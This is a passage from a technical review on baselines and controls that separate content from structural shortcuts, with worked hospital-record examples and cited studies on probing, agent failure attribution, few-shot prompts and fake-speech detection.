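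Xu and Gao therefore ran a separate experiment on 468 failures from a single type of task. They compared a classifier that uses the words of each turn with a structural classifier that uses only the turn's role, position and length, and markers that separate thoughts from actions. The word-based classifier did better on inserted errors, finding 64.2% against 44.6%. On natural errors, the structural classifier found 63.1% and the word-based classifier 58.1%, so the wording gave no advantage there.

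The choice of metric can also hide the difference between a model and a trivial baseline. A third benchmark, Aegis, tests whether a model can identify which agents in a conversation were at fault. Blaming every agent scores 49.2% on a metric that gives partial credit, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. On a metric that counts only the exact set of faulty agents, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

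Researchers still compare methods on these benchmarks. *DeFA* (2026) presents a new attribution method with 80.3% accuracy on "Pro", apparently Who&When Pro, against 72.0% for the strongest alternative. The audit has no evidence that *DeFA* uses the point where reasoning stops, and only 311 of the benchmark's 6,257 text runs have that cue. But ALFAgent and smolagents account for 57% of the text runs, and in nearly all of these a classifier can find the error from the text of single steps.

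## Baselines and controls that separate content from structure

GPT-4.1's score on one of the Aegis metrics meant little until Xu and Gao compared it with the trivial rule of blaming every agent. A mortality model's score also needs a comparison, and which one is chosen can change the conclusion.

### How the baseline changes the conclusion

Suppose a hospital compares predictors that receive different parts of the same patients' records.

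| What the predictor receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 0.50 |
| Structure only: the number, kinds and times of tests | 0.80 |
| The record without its laboratory results, after retraining | 0.81 |
| The full record | 0.86 |

Three calculations from this table suggest different things about the results:

$$\text{share of above-chance performance that survives removal} = \frac{0.81 - 0.50}{0.86 - 0.50} = 86\%$$

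$$\text{gain over structure} = 0.86 - 0.80 = 0.06$$

$$\text{gain as a share of the remaining headroom} = \frac{0.86 - 0.80}{1.00 - 0.80} = 30\%$$

The laboratory results look almost useless by the 86% figure but valuable by the 30% figure, which reflects the drop in wrongly ranked pairs from 20% with structure alone to 14% with the full record. Both figures are correct, but a hospital that already stores its test orders should care most about the gain of 0.06 and its practical value.

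The difference between 0.80 and 0.81 is a useful check on the removal. If the record without results had scored 0.84, it would probably contain leftover content or a structural variable that the baseline lacks.

The gain also depends on which variables the baseline includes. The hospital could start with the total count and add the rest in stages:

| Structure-only baseline | AUROC | Gain from the full record |
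|---|---|---|
| Total count | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Total count and timing | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Typed counts and timing | 0.80 | 0.06 |

Typed counts partly reflect what doctors suspected, so the 0.06 figure leaves out some clinical content and the 0.14 figure includes some structure. Reporting all three rows avoids having to settle where structure ends and content begins.

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, applied the same arithmetic to 36 prediction tasks from Nature, Science, Cell and related journals. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 5, to build a reasonable baseline for each task. They divided the baseline's lead over a trivial predictor by the published deep learning model's lead over the same predictor. The median ratio was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the baseline matched or outperformed the published model.

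These baselines received the full inputs, so the result shows that simpler methods often suffice, not that the content is unnecessary. Claude could also read the published score for most tasks. Still, the study shows that a score far above chance is little evidence of a new method's merits.

### Conditional probing

Researchers can compare content with structure inside a model by using a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's internal representation. They usually train one probe on the representation and another on a baseline, then subtract the baseline's score from the representation's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can miss what the representation adds to the baseline.

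In their example, a representation encodes only the exceptions to words' usual parts of speech, such as "book", usually a noun, used as a verb in "book a table". Exceptions are rare, so a probe on this representation does worse than a probe on the word's identity. The subtraction therefore gives a negative number, even though the representation contains exactly the information that the word's identity leaves out.

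Let B be the baseline, φ(X) the representation of input X, and Perf a probe's performance. The usual comparison is

$$\text{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

and conditional probing replaces it with

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

The square brackets mean that the probe receives both parts side by side. Zeros replace the missing representation so that both probes have inputs of the same size. Both probes receive B, so the representation has to supply only what B lacks.

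In the earlier example, the content feature C carries 0.531 bits about the outcome and the structural variable S carries 0.390. Subtracting S's score from C's gives 0.141 bits, but adding C to S gains 0.291 bits. The subtraction understates C's contribution by 0.150 bits, which is the information about the outcome that S adds beyond C. Reversing the subtraction gives S a score of −0.141 bits, even though its contribution is positive.

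Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on ELMo, an early language model with two contextual layers, using word embeddings that ignore context as the baseline. With plain subtraction, the first and second layers scored 0.20 and 0.16 bits for parts of speech, which suggests that the second layer had lost information. With conditional probing, they scored 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information the embeddings already contained. The choice of method made less difference for some other properties, and none for sentiment in the second layer.

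Their probes are linear, so the scores measure what a linear classifier can extract, which may be less than the representation contains. A researcher who wants to measure content beyond structure can use counts, times and the mask as B. The gain of 0.06 in the hospital example is already a comparison of this kind, because the full record includes the structure. If the hospital had trained the second model on the laboratory values alone, the difference between the two scores would be a plain subtraction.

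### Floors, ceilings and headroom

The 30% in the hospital example is calculated against a perfect AUROC of 1.00. If some deaths are unpredictable from any record and the best achievable AUROC is 0.90, the full model closes 60% of the gap between the structure-only score and the best achievable one.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, builds this correction into probing. Let T be the quantity that a probe predicts, O a declared set of simple inputs and I the full input. The floor and the ceiling are the largest shares of T's variance that any predictor could explain from O and from I:

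$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

The headroom is the distance between them. If a probe on the representation H explains a share R²_H, the fraction of the headroom it recovers is

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

A probe can score below the floor if the representation has lost some of the simple inputs, and U_H is then negative.

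Garg trained small transformers to combine simulated studies of the same effect, each reporting an estimate and its sampling variance. The studies also differ by a hidden amount. To weight the estimates correctly, the transformer has to infer this amount from their scatter. The probe predicts the logarithm of the studies' total precision, and the floor uses only the reported variances. Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise dominated.

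| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the ceiling fell even more steeply because the noisier estimates contained less information about the hidden differences. The lower score therefore doesn't by itself show that the transformer's representation failed. Conditional probing doesn't correct for the lower ceiling. With linear probes, its gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

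Headroom can also shrink because the floor rises, which happens when the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity and the simple inputs can predict it. Garg found that floors differed widely between real single-cell datasets. The structural variable was sequencing depth, which records how thoroughly a machine sampled each cell, and the target was a measure of how precisely the data determine a gene's activity. A probe on scGPT, a model of gene activity, scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Depth alone scored 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, so the probe recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

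Text-only baselines also change how we should read well-known claims about language models. Probes on Llama-2-Chat had predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that used only short strings of text from the conversations reached 92% to 98%. Garg concludes that these scores can't show whether the model represents its users. The evidence that models represent truth is stronger. When Garg trained a text classifier on statements comparing numbers and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, which is chance level, while the published probes had reached 97%.

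The method's weak point is the ceiling, which Garg could compute exactly for simulated data but had to estimate for the cells and set to 1 for most of the language-model probes. U_H is too high if either the ceiling or the floor is set too low. The ceiling is unknown for hospital records, so studies should report the share of headroom beside the raw scores and state the ceiling they assumed. Garg recommends choosing the simple inputs before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several nested baselines where no single choice is obvious.

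### Controls that keep the structure

A baseline measures how well structure predicts by itself. Controls instead keep some of the structure constant while the content varies, or the reverse.

| Control | What stays fixed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Length matching | The distribution of lengths in each outcome group | Differences in timing or types of event between records of equal length |
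| Comparison within groups | The ward, task or range of test counts | Structure that varies inside a group |
| Shuffling content between records | Slots, counts, times and the overall distribution of values | Content that the shuffled records have in common |
| Constant content in intact slots | Slots, counts, times and mask | Content elsewhere in the record |
| Random text of equal length | Prompt layout and number of tokens | Other ways in which random text differs from real text |

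**Length matching** means choosing records so that length no longer predicts the outcome. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measure the quality of a match on a scale that would also suit lengths. Their classifiers identify which English translation of the Bible a text comes from, so style is the target and the passage is the shortcut. With C for the passage and S for the translation, the overlap is

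$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

The parameter α sets how much the translations overlap. Each passage appears in only one translation at α = 0, which gives away the answer, and in all of them at α = 1, which removes the clue. With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 was 94.9% accurate on test data with the same shortcut but 55.3% accurate at α = 1, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier trained at α = 1 was between 85% and 88% accurate at every level of overlap. The first classifier would have looked better on an ordinary test set, which has the same shortcut as the training data.

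To apply the formula to hospital records, a researcher would replace C with the number of tests and S with the outcome. If too few survivors had as many tests as the patients with the longest records, matching may exclude those patients, so the result may not apply to the sickest patients.

**Comparison within groups** keeps all the records but compares only those from the same group, as the within-task AUROC does for AI agents. Wide groups remove only part of the structural effect. For example, among patients with 10 to 19 tests, those with 19 are probably sicker than those with 10. Baselines can also differ by group. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) matches a position-only baseline to each part of a benchmark.

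Researchers who use **shuffling** need to decide exactly what to shuffle. Shuffling results between patients breaks the link between values and outcomes while each record keeps the same slots for results. This can create impossible records unless the researcher uses a method such as conditional permutation. Shuffling events within one record tests only their order, because the record keeps all its content.

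Shuffling events can leave information about their original order in the data. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence*, predicted whether an internet route would change within 30 seconds, using recent updates from another observation point. When they shuffled the updates, each one kept its age, so a model could still work out the sequence. They therefore removed the ages and compared chronological order with random order. Prediction loss was 2.58% lower with chronological order for logistic regression and 1.20% lower for boosted trees.

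Compared with a fixed, non-chronological listing of the same updates, chronological order improved logistic regression by 0.96%. Boosted trees did 0.32% worse with chronological order, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the apparent value of chronology therefore came from the disorder that shuffling adds.

### Constant content in intact slots

Deleting content often also deletes the slots that held it, such as the events in a record, and a model may have been using the number of slots to make its predictions. Replacing the content with the same constant in every record removes the content but keeps the slots, so the effect of losing the content can be measured separately.

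*Staged Semantic Distillation* (Niu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used this control on a small model that imitates 200 language-model agents trading in a simulated market. The small model has slots for each agent's history, which hold vectors encoding the agent's written analyses and reasons. Niu and colleagues trained versions with each agent's own history, with histories shuffled among records from the same date, and with one constant vector in place of every history vector.

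They also varied the training schedule so that, in half of the versions, the slots sometimes held the model's own output, as they do when the model runs without the agents. The table gives the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on buying and selling decisions) when it runs by itself.

| Content of the history slots | With own output in training | Without own output |
|---|---|---|
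| The agent's own history | 77.8% | 71.9% |
| Shuffled within the date | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Constant | 78.6% | 75.3% |

An ordinary ablation would have wrongly credited the agents' written reasoning with a 2.2-point gain in accuracy. Accuracy fell by that much when the researchers removed the history slots and retrained the model, but the model did just as well with a meaningless constant in those slots as with the reasoning. The gain came from the training schedule, which was also lost when the slots were removed.

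The content did seem to matter in another test, where the model received the agents' recorded analyses instead of generating its own. Versions trained on shuffled or constant histories scored 4.0 to 4.5 points lower. All versions received the same real analyses during the test, so the difference comes from what they learned in training.

Under the constant control, the model still received the current news, the agent's persona and the state of its account, so this control tests only the history. Shuffling within a date preserves whatever all agents wrote about that day's market. The study covers one recorded simulation, with three training runs for each control.

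A constant can cause spoofing in a frozen model, as zeros do, but a retrained model can learn that it means nothing.

### Random text of equal length

Prompts for language models often include worked examples, called demonstrations, which add content but also make the prompt much longer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, separates these two effects in 12 models by replacing the demonstrations with random text of the same length.

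Ovcharov measures how far a model's internal representation moves when demonstrations are added to a prompt for classifying news. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so 0 means the direction has not changed. Ovcharov then subtracts the shift caused by random text and calls the remainder the content delta.

| Model | Shift from demonstrations | Shift from random text | Share due to length |
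|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 45% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 14% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 11% |

These four include the highest and lowest shares among the 12 models. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 40% to 79%, but only three models reach 40%.)

Llama's shift is larger than that of most other models, but most of it came from the longer prompt. Demonstrations also lowered Llama's accuracy by 2.5 points, so without the control, a researcher might have concluded that they distorted its representation.

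Across the ten models that gave valid answers, those with a larger content delta benefited more from demonstrations, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Ovcharov contrasts this with a correlation of 0.20 for the raw shift, but the figures listed for each model give a rank correlation of about 0.4, which weakens the contrast. Leaving out Granite also lowers the correlation for content delta to 0.50. The control clearly changes the interpretation of Llama, but ten models are too few to establish the general pattern.

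Besides lacking the meaning of demonstrations, random text has unusual words and no grammar, and a model may react to those differences too. Ovcharov suggests shuffled demonstrations and demonstrations with wrong labels as finer controls. The subtraction also assumes that the effects of length and content are additive, which may not hold for cosine distances.

### Removing structure instead of content

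The complementary test keeps the content and removes the structure. In hospital records, for example, researchers could keep only the first result of each routine test, include the same set of tests for every patient and replace the times with a standard schedule. If a frozen model then does much worse, it was probably relying on the structure, provided the altered records still look realistic.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, ran a similar test on a language model that predicts whether an immune receptor binds to a protein fragment. The model received reports from five analysis tools and had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.493 for a version without them. It seemed to have learned to use biological evidence.

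One report contained a file name that included the database identifier of a protein structure. The identifier has no biological meaning, but some prefixes were more common among binding pairs. The researchers replaced all the identifiers with a placeholder and, as a control, separately replaced the sequences of the protein fragments.

| Input to the same trained model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.814 |
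| Without identifiers | 0.497 |
| Without protein fragments | 0.815 |

Removing the shortcut eliminated the model's entire advantage, but removing a piece of biological information, as a control, made no difference. The control shows that a placeholder doesn't always disrupt this model. The experiment covers one dataset and one model, and the researchers note that redaction may also remove signals correlated with the identifiers.

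Running both tests helps when content and structure overlap. If a model trained on hospital records loses little accuracy when either the laboratory values or the structure is removed, each can largely replace the other, which neither test could show alone.

### Silence in fake-speech detection

Synthetic speech detection has the longest record of researchers finding a structural shortcut and trying to remove it. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset, had longer silences at the beginning and end than most fakes. Speech synthesizers usually don't produce these silences.

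Müller and colleagues gave a small network only the length of each recording's opening silence, and it detected fakes with an equal error rate of 15.1%. This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine recordings as often as it accepts fakes, and guessing gives 50%. Three stronger networks had error rates of 5.9% to 8.3% on complete recordings, but at least 19% when the team trimmed the silence or used random 2.4-second clips, which is worse than the small network did with silence length alone.

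Retraining RawNet2, an established detector, on trimmed audio raised its error rate from 3.6% to 15.5%. In the same study, trimming only the test recordings raised another network's error rate from 7.4% to 35.3%.

Müller and colleagues point out that silence also has legitimate content, because a synthesizer may fail to imitate the faint noise of a real room. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) found that the proportion of silence mattered most for detecting speech generated from text, while the sound of the silence mattered most for detecting converted voices. Trimming the silence removes both cues, so the resulting rise in error overstates the role of duration.

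Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a small classifier on each layer of a frozen speech model, WavLM. They ran all four combinations of training and testing with and without silence. The table gives the error rates for one version of the classifier on the fourth layer.

| Training audio | Tested with silence | Tested without silence |
|---|---|---|
| With silence | 1.48% | 7.75% |
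| Without silence | 5.37% | 5.99% |

The top row shows that the first classifier relied on silence. The bottom right cell shows that a classifier retrained without silence can still reach an error of 5.99%. Trimming the test audio while keeping the model frozen adds 6.27 points to the error, and retraining recovers 1.76 of them. Across all layers, trimming only the test audio added between 6.3 and 19.9 points.

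A predictor that used only silence had an error rate of 18.8% on ASVspoof 2019. This shortcut didn't transfer to a collection of recordings of public figures, where the error rate was 49.2%, which is practically chance.

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, added four seconds of silence to the start of each fake recording instead of removing silence. This raised one detector's error score, a weighted sum of its two kinds of mistake, from 0.004 to about 0.26. Adding newer training data didn't fix the problem, because the newer recordings had the same imbalance.

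Another of their detectors, trained with random trimming, added noise, echoes and other alterations, was much less sensitive. Its cost rose only from 0.203 to about 0.30. But it did far worse than the first detector on the original recordings and no better on the altered ones, so removing the dependence on silence didn't by itself produce a good detector. The other alterations, rather than the trimming, may explain its weaker results.

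Some studies now control for silence. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) trims it before training. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) instead adds a detector that uses only silence length, so that readers can compare its evidence with that of the other detectors.

### What a structure-only score can't settle

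A strong structure-only baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but the full model may not use it. The same problem arises in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes classifiers that beat chance with the hypothesis alone, which shows that the hypotheses contain information about the answers. To find out whether a model with both sentences ignores the premise, a researcher has to change the premise and check whether the answer changes.

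A weak partial-input baseline doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with an artificial dataset. They add one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the two words together determine the answer.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
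| **Premise has A** | Follows | Neutral | Contradicts |
| **Premise has C** | Contradicts | Follows | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradicts | Follows |

Each code word appears equally often with every answer, so the code word in one sentence does not help predict the answer. A model that receives both sentences can learn the table and get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

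Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI, a real dataset. A classifier given only the hypothesis was 70.1% accurate, and one also given the last noun of the premise was 74.6% accurate. The second classifier correctly labeled 15% of the examples that the first got wrong. For example, the noun "camera" helped it label "The young boy is crying" as contradicting the premise, probably because children near cameras in the training data tend to smile.

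Structural variables can combine in the same way. For example, many tests at night might predict death even if neither the number of tests nor the time of day predicts it alone. A baseline can also miss a shortcut when the input contains too much irrelevant material. In the receptor study, a simple text classifier scored at most 0.49 on all five tool reports together but 0.64 on the report with the identifier in its file name alone. Training separate baselines on each part of the input, and then on combinations, makes such failures less likely but can't rule them out.

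### When content causes the count

The content of events sometimes affects how many events there are, but matching on counts assumes that the count is a nuisance variable. Suppose 1,000 patients each have one troponin test, and doctors usually order two more if the result is abnormal. Suppose also that the risk of death is 40% after an abnormal first result and 10% after a normal one, regardless of the number of tests.

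| First result | Tests | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 3 | 450 | 180 |
| Abnormal | 1 | 50 | 20 |
| Normal | 3 | 50 | 5 |
| Normal | 1 | 450 | 45 |

Among the patients who died, 80% had an abnormal first result, compared with 40% of the survivors, so the first result has an AUROC of 0.70. The number of tests has an AUROC of 0.66, and adding it to the first result does not improve prediction.

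If a researcher compares only patients with the same number of tests, the AUROC of the troponin result falls to 0.58. The number of tests predicts death only because it reflects the troponin result, so matching on it discards real content and makes the number of tests seem to explain most of troponin's predictive power.

The loss affects the ranking of patients but not the estimated risk. Among patients with the same number of tests, an abnormal result still means a 40% risk, compared with 10% for a normal result, so reporting risks alongside the AUROC would reveal the problem. A better solution is to match only on tests that doctors ordered before the first result was available. Every patient in the example had one such test, so the AUROC would stay at 0.70.

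That solution needs reliable times for both orders and results. It also can't separate content from structure when an unrecorded observation, such as a patient's grey skin, led to the order.

### A reporting procedure

1. State the decision that the test should inform, and choose the baseline before looking at any scores. A hospital deciding whether to collect laboratory results needs the gain over the data it already has. A hospital worried about changes in ordering habits needs to know what its current model relies on.
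2. List the structural variables in the input, including record length, padding and the mask. Note which of them could be consequences of the content.
3. Train structure-only baselines in stages, from the total count to typed counts and timing. Use the same patients, data split and tuning effort as for the full model.
4. Remove the content, inspect some altered records for leftovers, and retrain.
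5. Retrain with constant content in the original slots, and again with content shuffled between comparable records. If either version matches the full model, the slots or the training procedure may explain the gain.
6. Test the original trained model in both directions, by replacing content while keeping structure and then the reverse. Use realistic replacements, such as conditional permutation for tables or noisy linear imputation for images, and include a sham edit of the same size.
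7. Repeat the main comparison within groups and, if possible, at a site where people record data differently.
8. Report the chance, structure-only, content-removed and full scores in one table, with AUPRC beside AUROC. Give a confidence interval for the gain over structure by resampling the same patients for both models, and state the assumed ceiling beside any share of headroom.
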